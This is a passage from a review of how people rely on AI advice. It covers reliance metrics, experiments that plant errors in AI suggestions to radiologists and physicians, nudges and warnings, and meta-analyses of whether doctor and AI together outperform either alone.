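The research group has also changed its definition of appropriate reliance. An earlier version of the method, in *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), required both scores to be better than a random choice between the two answers. The 2023 definition requires the person and AI together to outperform each of them alone. The doctor, who scored 68% and 58%, meets the 2022 requirement but not the 2023 one.

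### Answers that are numbers

RAIR and RSR need answers that are right or wrong. For estimates, such as the share of tumour cells in a tissue image, the usual score is the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI estimates 60% and she settles on 50%, the weight is 0.5. It would be 0 if she kept her first estimate and 1 if she adopted the AI's, and it is undefined when the two estimates are equal. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, give the formula with absolute differences, which removes the direction of the change. A pathologist who dropped from 40% to 30% in response to the AI's 60% would also score 0.5.

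Schemmer and colleagues (2022) object that the weight of advice measures how much advice people take but ignores whether the advice is good. The pathologist's move from 40% to 50% cut her error from 15 points to 5 if the true share of tumour cells was 55%, but raised it from 5 points to 15 if the true share was 35%.

The average weight still has a sensible target. If neither the person nor the AI is biased and their errors are unrelated, the combined estimate is most accurate when the AI's weight is *V*ₕ/(*V*ₕ + *V*ₐ), where *V*ₕ and *V*ₐ are the variances of the person's and the AI's errors. An AI as accurate as the pathologist should get a weight of 0.5, and one whose typical error is half the size of hers should get 0.8. A pathologist who always moved halfway to the AI's answer would give the first AI the right weight and the second too little.

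### Eight patterns and three views of appropriate reliance

Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026) keep the cases of agreement that Schemmer and colleagues discard. In *Calibrating Reliance*, they record whether the first answer, the advice and the final answer were each right or wrong, which gives eight *reliance patterns*. The pattern names in the table below are their own, and the traditional labels come from Raees and Papangelis. The last column shows how many of the doctor's 100 scans fit each pattern.

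| First answer | AI | Final answer | Reliance pattern | Traditional label | Scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | detrimental reliance | over-reliance | 8 |
| wrong | wrong | right | beneficial under-reliance | appropriate | 0 |
| wrong | right | wrong | detrimental self-reliance | under-reliance | 7 |
| wrong | right | right | beneficial over-reliance | appropriate | 15 |
| right | wrong | wrong | detrimental over-reliance | over-reliance | 5 |
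| right | wrong | right | beneficial self-reliance | appropriate | 7 |
| right | right | wrong | detrimental under-reliance | under-reliance | 0 |
| right | right | right | beneficial reliance | appropriate | 58 |

Raees and Papangelis find three competing views of appropriate reliance in their 22 studies. Ten studies use the traditional view, that people should accept right advice and reject wrong advice. As the table shows, this view counts every case where the final answer is right as appropriate, so the doctor's share of appropriate cases equals her accuracy, 80%. Another ten use Schemmer and colleagues' view, which considers only the 34 disagreements. The doctor ends up right in 22 of those, or 65%. The remaining two use Cabitza's "dominance" view and measure whether the machine's influence on the person did good or harm. A claim that people relied appropriately on an AI therefore means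 little unless the reader knows which cases the researchers counted.

Campagner and colleagues tried to turn the eight patterns into a single score. They count every case in which the person and the AI first disagree and the person's final answer is right, and every case in which the person abandons a wrong answer that the AI shared. If the two agree throughout, the case counts only if the person's confidence rose when both were right or fell when both were wrong. The score is the number of counted cases divided by the total number of cases. For the doctor, 22 cases count automatically and another 66 depend on her confidence, so the same answers could score anywhere from 0.22 to 0.88. A doctor who is already certain of her right answers scores lower because her confidence can't rise.

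Campagner and colleagues applied this and other measures to about 15,000 decisions from four studies of medical diagnosis. They report 330 clinicians, but the samples they describe add up to 314. Two of the studies show why agreement is a poor measure of reliance. Twelve radiologists reading knee scans agreed with the AI in 71% of their final answers, and seven orthopaedists looking for spinal fractures agreed in 72%. The researchers also calculated an *influence index*, which is agreement with the AI after the advice minus agreement before it, both corrected for chance. The index was 0.27 for the orthopaedists and zero for the radiologists, whose agreement with the AI did not rise after they saw its advice.

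The radiologists also scored 6.94 on *self-anchoring bias*, an odds ratio that compares how often people keep a wrong answer despite right advice with how often they correct it. They kept roughly six or seven wrong answers for every one they corrected. It is less clear whether this should be called a bias. Unaided, the radiologists were 79% accurate and the AI was 80% accurate, so by refusing all of its advice they would have misread only about one more scan in 100 than by accepting all of it. They missed the chance to combine their strengths with the AI's, but to do that they would have had to tell its good advice from its bad.

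The matching score for automation bias divides the odds of abandoning a right answer for wrong advice by the odds of keeping it. With *N* cases, *a* right answers abandoned and *k* kept, it is [*a*/(*N* − *a*)] / [*k*/(*N* − *k*)]. A score of 1 means that people abandoned as many right answers as they kept. Campagner and colleagues equate this with an RSR of 0, but by the formula it is an RSR of 50%. They see no significant sign of automation bias in values close to or below 1, and the four studies' scores range from 0.02 to 0.30. The doctor gave up five of her 12 right answers and scores 0.70, so by this standard she shows no significant sign of automation bias. A score below 1 means only that people resisted wrong advice more often than they followed it, so the AI may still have misled them.

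The single score for appropriate reliance needs even more caution. Campagner and colleagues report 0.51 for all four studies together. Cabitza and colleagues, an overlapping team, report 0.28 using the same formula on the same studies. Different ways of pooling could explain only some of that gap, because the two papers also give different scores (0.52 and 0.17) for one study, in which 21 medical professionals read heart tracings.

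### Trust questionnaires

Asking people how much they trust an AI is much easier than recording two answers to every question, and 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review collected some kind of subjective rating. Raees and Papangelis argue that these ratings are not a substitute for measuring appropriate reliance. A person may trust a system because it tends to agree with her, or distrust it but have to use it anyway, and neither attitude shows whether she can recognise its mistakes.

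In the hotel-review experiment, Schemmer and colleagues had participants rate their trust in the AI on a seven-point scale after the task. Average trust was 4.45 without highlights and 4.40 with them, so the ratings did not reflect the nine-point difference in RAIR. People who reported more trust had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, so they accepted more good advice and more bad advice. In signal detection terms, trust was associated with the criterion, and there is no sign that it was associated with sensitivity. A trust questionnaire may help predict how often people will follow an AI, but it is a poor guide to how well they will tell good advice from bad.

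Even the first of those uses is doubtful on this evidence. The standardised coefficients linking trust to the two scores were only 0.06 and −0.05. Participants rated their trust last, so some may have reported trust because they had just followed the AI often.

### What asking for a first answer changes

The main weakness of these scores is that they need the two-step format, which changes the behaviour they measure. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge this and call their measurement an approximation of real behaviour. They suggest that their participants may have accepted so little good advice because they anchored on their first answer.

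The clinician studies have the same problem, because they all asked for the clinician's own diagnosis first. Cabitza and colleagues found that clinicians kept their diagnosis in 72% of the cases where the AI contradicted it, and concluded that ignoring good advice was more common than following bad advice. Asking for the diagnosis first may have produced part of that result.

In an experiment that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed, Fogliato and colleagues had online participants predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction together with the defendant's profile, while others made their own prediction first and revised it after seeing the AI's. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups, but Guo and colleagues found that those who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering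 first seems to have brought people closer to the right amount of reliance without making them better at choosing when to rely on the AI. If that holds more widely, sensitivity may carry over from the laboratory to the workplace better than RAIR or RSR separately, but one reanalysis is weak evidence.

Schemmer and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by training a model on answers that people gave without AI and using it to estimate what each participant would have answered alone. Researchers could then show the advice immediately. The estimates would have to be very accurate, because their errors don't cancel out. If such a model got the doctor's first answer wrong on one scan in ten, at random, about six of the 58 scans that she and the AI both had right would look like cases where the AI had corrected her. Her RAIR would appear to be 75% instead of 68%, and her RSR 54% instead of 58%,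 so she would seem more dependent on the AI than she is. A simpler precaution is to ask a random half of the participants for a first answer and compare the two halves' final answers, which at least shows how much asking changed them.

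## Doctors given deliberately wrong AI advice

In several medical experiments, doctors see the AI's advice from the start instead of first answering on their own. The researchers plant errors in the advice, then compare cases with right and wrong advice, or doctors who received errors with doctors who did not.

### Radiologists reading mammograms

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram was shown with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The accuracy figures below come from *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review written for sonographers.

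| Radiologist's experience | Accuracy with right suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | about 80% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | about 80% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | about 80% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced readers were correct about four-fifths of the time when the AI was right and about a fifth of the time when it was wrong. This is what one would expect if they followed the AI four times out of five in both cases, so there is no sign that they could tell right suggestions from wrong ones. (BI-RADS has several categories, so some of their wrong answers may have differed from the AI's.) The very experienced readers did better, but only when the AI was wrong, so an experiment with no planted errors would have found almost no difference between novices and experts.

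Every mammogram came with an AI suggestion, so nobody knows how these radiologists would have scored alone, and the fall from 80% to 20% doesn't measure the harm the AI did. If the inexperienced radiologists would have got 60% right alone, good advice raised their accuracy by 20 points and bad advice lowered it by 40. A wrong category also doesn't always mean a missed cancer, as it may only bring a patient back for an unnecessary check. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) classes evidence from simulated reading experiments as a signal, which can suggest a hypothesis but not demonstrate it.

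A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, provides the missing comparison because its nine readers judged 20 cases both with and without AI. On brain scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The AI's mistakes therefore misled the inexperienced readers. The result for the very experienced readers is weaker evidence because it rests on 30 readings.

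More experienced doctors were also less affected by wrong AI advice in a study of 20 radiology residents by Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026), *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. The residents read written reports of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Each case had one version with a sound estimate and one with a wrong estimate, and each resident saw only one version. Residents in their first three years recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was sound and 45.3% when it was wrong. For residents in their fourth and fifth years, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%.

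These trainees may have resisted wrong advice more than Dratsch's most experienced radiologists partly because the planted errors were so large. Atman and colleagues' wrong estimates differed from the sound ones by 33 to 80 percentage points, and the advanced residents gave them a median confidence rating of 1 out of 5. Someone who knows what harmless lumps look like can easily doubt a high cancer risk given alongside a description of one. The residents also read descriptions that already identified the relevant findings, whereas the radiologists had to find them in the image.

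Researchers simulate the advice in these experiments so that it contains enough errors and they know where each one is. The University of California, San Francisco, gives "experimental control" as the reason for simulating the AI in another trial, where half of the predictions are misleading.

Deliberately planted errors may fall on different images from the ones a real system would get wrong. Real systems tend to fail on unusual or ambiguous images, which doctors may also find hard. If an experimenter attaches a wrong label to a clear image, the doctor should be able to catch the error, but a real system might never make it. So 19.8% is not an estimate of how radiologists would do when any particular product fails.

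### Physicians using a language model

Diagnosing a patient is a more open-ended task than rating an image. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial of planted errors in diagnostic reasoning, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results.

The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For each case, they could consult a ready-made recommendation from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual references. Half of the physicians received recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases, and the other half received the original recommendations. In its registration of the study, Lahore University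 of Management Sciences describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says that trained doctors should be able to identify them.

The primary outcome was a diagnostic reasoning score from 0 to 100%, with credit for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final choice and sensible next steps. Three physicians graded the responses without knowing which group each participant was in. Participants given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the leading diagnosis alone, the adjusted difference was 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

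These averages probably understate the effect of a flawed recommendation. The score covers all six cases, but the two groups received different advice on only three. If the other three were unaffected, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. The averages also include physicians who never looked at the advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT.

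The 14-point difference is also hard to interpret because no group worked without ChatGPT. According to the registration, the method "precisely quantifies automation bias", but the harm depends on how the physicians would have scored on their own. If they would have averaged 80%, the unaltered advice raised scores by about five points and the flawed advice lowered them by about seven, so only the seven points were harm. If they would have averaged 73%, the flawed advice did no net harm, and the whole difference was the benefit of good advice. The trial did show that the quality of the advice still affects physicians who have had 20 hours of training. It could not test whether the training helped, because everyone had received it.

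### A nudge with a second opinion built in

The same team then tested a way to reduce automation bias. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a preprint posted on medRxiv on 2 June 2026, describes a trial with 72 physicians. All had been trained in using AI, and the registration required at least ten hours of training. Everyone worked through six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the six contained planted errors. The groups differed only in whether they saw a behavioural nudge, a change in how information is presented that doesn't restrict people's choices.

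The nudge consisted of a line at the top of the panel giving ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, to remind physicians that it is fallible, and a traffic light beside each recommendation. According to the registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation. The light was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange otherwise.

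Qazi and colleagues report that physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9) on the trial's primary outcome, again a diagnostic reasoning score. The interval includes both a barely worthwhile benefit and one nearly twice the estimate.

It is less clear that the nudge made physicians more vigilant. A red light gives information about a particular recommendation, so physicians could have improved simply by trusting the light. That would still be useful, but they would be relying on a second automated system to catch the first one's errors. The trial also can't show whether the accuracy line contributed anything, because the two cues were shown together. A group that saw only the accuracy line would have helped separate their effects.

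Planted errors may make this kind of safeguard look more effective than it is. GPT-5.1 was one of the three raters, and the recommendations came from ChatGPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 might never have made the mistakes that researchers inserted, but it may well endorse its own, and models trained on similar material may share them. The light could therefore be red more often for planted errors than for natural ones. Researchers could check this by testing the nudge on ChatGPT's own mistakes, though they would have to collect enough of them first.

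The second trial is not an independent replication of the first. Both have the same six authors, and both use six vignettes, three flawed recommendations, sessions of about 75 minutes, and participants from the same country with similar training. The registrations do not identify the vignettes, so it is unclear whether both trials used the same ones. The listed exclusion criteria also do not stop a physician from taking part in both.

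The two trials' scores are not comparable, so they don't show that the nudge recovered about half of the 14 points lost to flawed advice. The leading diagnosis was worth up to two points in the first trial, according to the entry that Lahore University of Management Sciences filed in a registry of social science experiments in April 2025. In the nudge trial it was worth up to 18, while most other items were worth a point or less, according to the registration as reproduced by Syfrah (2026). The nudge trial also had no group with error-free advice, so it did not measure how much flawed advice lowered scores.

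### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings in three experiments with an invented disease. Participants decided whether a patient was ill by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in a picture of tissue. After showing in practice trials that they could do this, they classified 60 samples with labels from a fictitious AI and 25 more without them.

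The AI was right on 50 of the 60 samples. It was wrong on the ten with 40% dark cells and 60% light cells, a difference people could see if they looked. This let Vicente and Matute test whether people followed the AI's mistakes and whether they kept making them after it was removed.

In the first experiment, 175 university students read one of three introductions. One said that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another said that 80% were correct, and the third didn't mention accuracy. The groups did not differ in errors over the first five wrong recommendations. Over the next five, students who had read nothing about accuracy made more errors than before, and significantly more than those who had read that 20% were wrong, whose errors stayed fairly constant.

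Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising errors works better than emphasising accuracy, and that it reduces the tendency to acquire the AI's bias. The first experiment supports neither claim well. The "20% wrong" group differed significantly from the uninformed group and the "80% correct" group did not, but the two informed groups did not differ significantly from each other (*p* = 0.997). The three groups also did not differ significantly in the unaided phase, where an acquired bias would appear, or on new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which they could have classified in line with the AI's bias.

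The later experiments give better evidence that warnings help. In the second, with 198 participants, a general message that AI can make errors and be biased reduced how much bias participants acquired. The third, with 243, added a group that classified every sample without AI. The warning gave some protection, but people who had the AI still made more errors than those who worked without it. Because it included this comparison, the third experiment is the clearest evidence here that wrong advice can leave people worse off than no advice, though the task was simple and the participants were not doctors.

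The uninformed students in the first experiment estimated, on average, that the AI had been wrong 22.3% of the time, the closest of the three groups to the true 16.7%. Yet they made the most errors on the samples where it was wrong. Skitka's flight-simulator students had likewise known that their gauges were reliable and followed bad instructions anyway. People who know roughly how often a system fails still don't know which of its answers are wrong, so a warning has to make them look at the evidence. Warnings don't always do this. In a chest X-ray experiment described in the review for sonographers, clinicians followed incorrect advice even after being told that the system was unreliable.

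### How many errors, and when

All of these experiments used far more errors than a hospital would accept, and they introduced them at different points.

| Experiment | Wrong advice | When errors could begin |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 50 mammograms | after ten right suggestions |
| Atman and colleagues | half of the evaluations | at once, in random order |
| Both trials by Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 vignettes, where errors were planted | at once, in random order |
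| Vicente and Matute | 10 of 60 samples | after ten right recommendations |

People learn to distrust advice that is often wrong. When half of the six recommendations are flawed, a physician has an even chance of seeing a flawed one in the first vignette. If she notices the error, she will probably read the next five more sceptically. That scepticism may hide automation bias and could also make people reject good advice.

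Early correct advice makes people rely on an AI more. Vicente and Matute kept errors out of the first ten trials because earlier studies had found that people who see an AI fail at the start follow it less, which would have interfered with their test of the warnings. Their uninformed students grew more inclined to follow the AI as the task went on, even though it had begun making errors. Dratsch and colleagues probably raised reliance too by starting with ten correct suggestions, but every radiologist saw them, so the experiment can't show by how much. Beck and colleagues' test with three early answers was probably too short to settle the question.

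Rare errors are also harder to notice. Psychologists know this from visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, found that people missed about 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but about 30% when only one in 100 did. People who seldom find a target decide more quickly that none is there.

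Mammography shows a similar pattern. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, radiologists working without AI read a test set with an unusually high share of cancers. They caught markedly more of those cancers than the original screening had, and also raised more false alarms. The share of cancers was not the only difference, since the test readers did not see the women's previous images. It is plausible that these findings extend to AI advice, with a wrong recommendation as the rare target, but this is only an analogy.

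Signal detection theory shows how large the effect could be even for someone behaving sensibly. Suppose a doctor's ability to tell wrong advice from right is *d′* = 2, and she considers accepting an error exactly as bad as rejecting good advice. If a share *q* of the advice is wrong, she makes the fewest mistakes by catching this share of the errors, where Φ converts a position on the normal curve into a proportion:

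share caught = Φ(*d′*/2 − ln[(1 − *q*)/*q*]/*d′*)

| Share of advice that is wrong | Share of errors she catches |
|---|---|
| 50% | 84% |
| 30% | 72% |
| 10% | 46% |
| 1% | 10% |

Her eyesight and knowledge are the same in every row, but she catches fewer errors when nearly all advice is right because most of her suspicions are then mistaken. If she thought accepting an error was 99 times as bad as rejecting good advice, she would catch 84% of errors in the last row too. Real people may adjust more or less than she does. But a result from a trial in which half of the advice was wrong can't be carried over to a clinic where 1% is wrong, and a safeguard that works at 50% needs a separate test at a realistic rate.

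Such a test would be expensive because, if only 1% of the advice were wrong, each radiologist would have to read 1,200 mammograms to encounter the 12 errors that Dratsch and colleagues included in 40. Researchers could instead recruit many more radiologists and give each one 100 mammograms, with wrong advice on only one. Each radiologist could then still encounter a mistake after a long run of good advice.

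### The ethics of planting errors

Planting errors usually involves some deception, because people who know which advice is wrong cannot be misled by it. Researchers can limit the deception by saying in the consent form that some of the advice may be incorrect. However, this statement closely resembles the general warning in Vicente and Matute's second experiment, so it may reduce the behaviour the trial is meant to measure.

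Public registration creates a similar difficulty. The registry entry for the first physician trial, public from 30 April 2025, stated that some recommendations would contain "deliberately flawed diagnostic information", so a physician who read it before taking part would have been forewarned. The nudge trial's registration lists only the graders as blinded, so it is unclear how much the participants knew.

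Debriefing, in which researchers explain afterwards what they concealed and why, matters more in medicine than in most psychology experiments. A doctor who has accepted a plausible but false argument about a real disease might rely on it when treating her next patient. Researchers therefore need to tell her which advice was wrong and what the right answer was, not just that some of it was wrong. Partly for ethical reasons, Vicente and Matute invented the disease, the images and the AI, so any bias their participants kept would not apply outside the laboratory. Thorough debriefing may also make doctors more suspicious in the next trial, which could distort its results.

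In vignette studies, the people at risk are the participants, who have agreed to take part, so an ethics committee can reasonably regard the danger as small. For example, Sun Yat-sen University's registration for a study of AI-aided decisions with no real patients lists the risks as the time it takes and possible mild frustration.

Trials in real clinics have to wait for the AI to make errors on its own, because planting one in a real patient's record would put someone at risk who gains nothing from the experiment and may not know about it. Few patients would consent to their doctor receiving false advice about their scan. Researchers could have a second doctor catch every planted error before it caused harm, but a missed error might leave a cancer untreated.

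As a compromise, researchers could slip old scans with known outcomes into a radiologist's normal queue, attach wrong AI advice to a few of them, and reveal each planted error before she moves on. No patient would be treated based on a planted error, and these errors could be as rare as real ones. The radiologist would have to agree in advance to occasional tests, and reading the old scans would leave her less time for current patients.

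## Whether doctor and AI together outperform the better of the two

Experiments with planted errors show what doctors do when an AI is wrong, but a hospital also needs to know how well doctors do with the AI over all their cases. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes *human augmentation*, where the person and AI together do better than the person alone, from *human-AI synergy*, where they do better than either alone.

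A person working with AI can easily do better than they would alone (augmentation) without doing better than both the person and the AI working separately (synergy). In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. The AI's help raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but they would have done better by copying all its answers. When the same researchers asked people to identify birds, there was synergy: people scored 81% alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

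The relevant standard depends on whether the AI could do the job alone. If the law requires a doctor to decide, the standard is augmentation, meaning that the doctor performs better with the AI than without it. Vaccaro and colleagues add that it may be worth including a person even if this lowers average accuracy, provided that the person prevents rare but disastrous errors.

### The 2024 trial of GPT-4

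Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. All of them could use their usual references, such as Google, and half could also use GPT-4. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training. As in Qazi and colleagues' first trial, blinded graders scored the physicians' reasoning as well as their diagnoses. The researchers also ran GPT-4 alone on the cases three times. This allowed three comparisons:

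- Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8).
- GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%, which was 16 points better than physicians without it after adjustment (2 to 30).
- GPT-4 alone also beat the physicians who were using it, by 16 points between the medians.

The trial therefore found no synergy and did not establish augmentation. Sánchez points out that the first interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one, so GPT-4 may still have made a difference.

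All 22 physicians whose transcripts survived had used GPT-4, but Goh and colleagues suggest that they may have prompted it poorly. The researchers had refined their own prompt over several attempts, so comparing the physicians with GPT-4 alone is partly a comparison of bad prompts with good ones. The scoring may also have favoured GPT-4, because a language model can write out the evidence for and against three diagnoses in seconds, while the physicians spent about nine minutes on each case. Sánchez notes that the trial tested none of the explanations that Goh and colleagues offer.

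Goh and colleagues also warn against concluding that GPT-4 should diagnose patients without a doctor. Clinicians had already selected and summarised the facts of each case, which is a large part of diagnosis.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled the results of 106 experiments. They preregistered their criteria and searched three databases for papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each paper had to report how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well the two did together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and these contained 370 effect sizes. To combine different measures, they converted each result to Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

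On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07).

The results differed by type of task, and the difference was statistically significant. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination did worse than the better performer alone (*g* = −0.27). It did better when people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19), though this estimate comes from only 34 effect sizes and its interval ran from −0.09 to 0.48. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes routine parts that the AI can take over, whereas in most decision experiments the person and the AI each make the whole decision and the person then picks one. Rating a mammogram is clearly a decision task, but the free-text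 reasoning in the GPT-4 trial is harder to classify.

The relative ability of people and AI mattered even more. Together they outperformed either alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did much worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). If that pattern holds, doctors and AI together will outperform the better of the two less often as AI overtakes doctors at more tasks, unless the way they work together changes.

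The pooled average is a poor guide to any particular tool, because 97.7% of the variation between results reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. The comparison is also slightly biased against the combination. The researchers identified the better performer from the scores, and the higher of two noisy scores is probably inflated by luck. If people and AI were equally good, each group had 25 members, and the AI's score were as noisy as the people's, a combination that was exactly as good would appear about 0.11 standard deviations worse on average. This bias shrinks as the gap between person and AI widens, so it probably explains little of the −0.54.

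### What has changed since

In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone report a new meta-analysis limited to generative AI, in which AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data. It covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier meta-analysis. As before, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.35; −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out outliers shrinks the deficit to −0.20. Only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone, so most research on generative AI still cannot show whether the combination outperformed both.

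In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations from the AI nor dividing the task between the person and the AI made a significant difference. In the new analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, and dividing the task was associated with better results on both standards. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat these findings as hypotheses for new experiments. They also checked their agents' decisions on only 30 papers at each stage, using an agent built on another company's model, which agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions made after reading the full paper.

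Pooling only the medical trials does not yet help much. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten eligible studies, but only two contributed to the estimate for diagnostic accuracy. The confidence interval for that estimate ran from a 92% fall to a 33-fold rise.

Individual trials are more informative. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool to Teammate*, responded to the GPT-4 trial by building a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate on the diagnosis. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave difficult kidney cases to 97 doctors, some of whom saw suggestions from GPT-5. The paper also reports results for Everett's two collaborative workflows. The last column of the table below shows how much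 of the gap between doctors alone and AI alone closed when the two were combined.

| Trial | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 92% | 76% | 11% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 90% | 82% and 85% | 47% and 67% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 77.1% | 57.5% | 51% |

The two later trials found that doctors with AI did better than doctors without it, but none of the three found that doctor and AI together outperformed the better of the two. The trials used different cases and scores, so the table doesn't prove that the newer workflows are better. In the kidney trial, the doctors without AI had no other references either, which made them easier to beat than Goh's control group.

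The kidney trial also shows where the remaining gap came from. Doctors in the AI group answered first and then saw GPT-5's suggestion. When they were wrong and GPT-5 was right, they corrected their answer in 85 of 178 cases, a relative AI reliance of 48%. Only one of 69 right answers turned wrong after a wrong suggestion. This may understate how often wrong suggestions misled doctors, because the 69 seem to be all of the right first answers, including those where GPT-5 was also right.

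The AI group's first answers were right only 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for doctors who never saw the AI. The groups may have differed by chance, or doctors may try less hard when they know help is coming. Either way, the 20-point difference between the groups is a fairer measure of the benefit than the 32-point improvement within the AI group.

Other trials have also found augmentation. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians decided how to treat patients in five written cases, and those with GPT-4 did better. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026) puts their gain at 6.5 percentage points and the extra time at about two minutes per case.

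Synergy is not the usual result in medical diagnosis, but there is at least one example of it. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which students using a language model made more accurate diagnoses than either students without it or the model alone.

An AI's score on written cases may also be too high a standard for comparison. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 clinical studies of language models, which found that the models beat people in only a third of direct comparisons, and less often as the tasks became more realistic. A doctor who scores below GPT-5 on a tidy case summary may still outperform it with a real patient.

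### A copilot in simulated consultations

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), doctors had to get the facts by talking to the patient. Thirteen family doctors in Spain each held 20 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. Each consultation was randomly assigned to take place with or without a copilot that listened in and showed the doctor possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to try. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the copilot.

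Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After adjustment, these included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with the copilot and 62.3% without it, a difference of 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). The doctors could not look anything up in either condition, so an ordinary reference work might have produced some of the same gain.

The benefit appeared largest in the hardest quarter of cases (44 points), while in the easiest quarter the doctors did about 8 points worse with the copilot. However, Cusacovich and colleagues defined hard cases as those that unassisted doctors often got wrong. If those doctors were merely unlucky on a case, it would count as hard, and the copilot's benefit on it would be overstated.

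The simulation does not settle whether doctor and copilot together outperform the better of the two. Assisted doctors did not differ significantly from the copilot alone, but the interval for the odds ratio (0.45 to 3.44) is wide enough that either could be much better. The copilot's own result also depended on the doctors, because it could only listen to their conversations and relied on them to ask the right questions.

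The most useful part of the design is that the copilot also ran in the unassisted consultations, hidden from the doctors. This let the researchers see how often doctors made the same mistakes as the copilot without seeing its suggestions. The researchers did not plant any of the copilot's mistakes. The table shows how often the doctor's first diagnosis matched the copilot's suggestion. The bottom row assumes that every consultation without a wrong suggestion had a right one.

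| | Copilot visible | Copilot hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |
| Copilot right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |

Doctors who saw the copilot's wrong suggestions matched 57% of them, but that figure alone would exaggerate the copilot's influence, because doctors who never saw the suggestions still matched 40%. The adjusted difference was 17 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 36.8. Because the interval includes zero, the result suggests overreliance but does not prove it.

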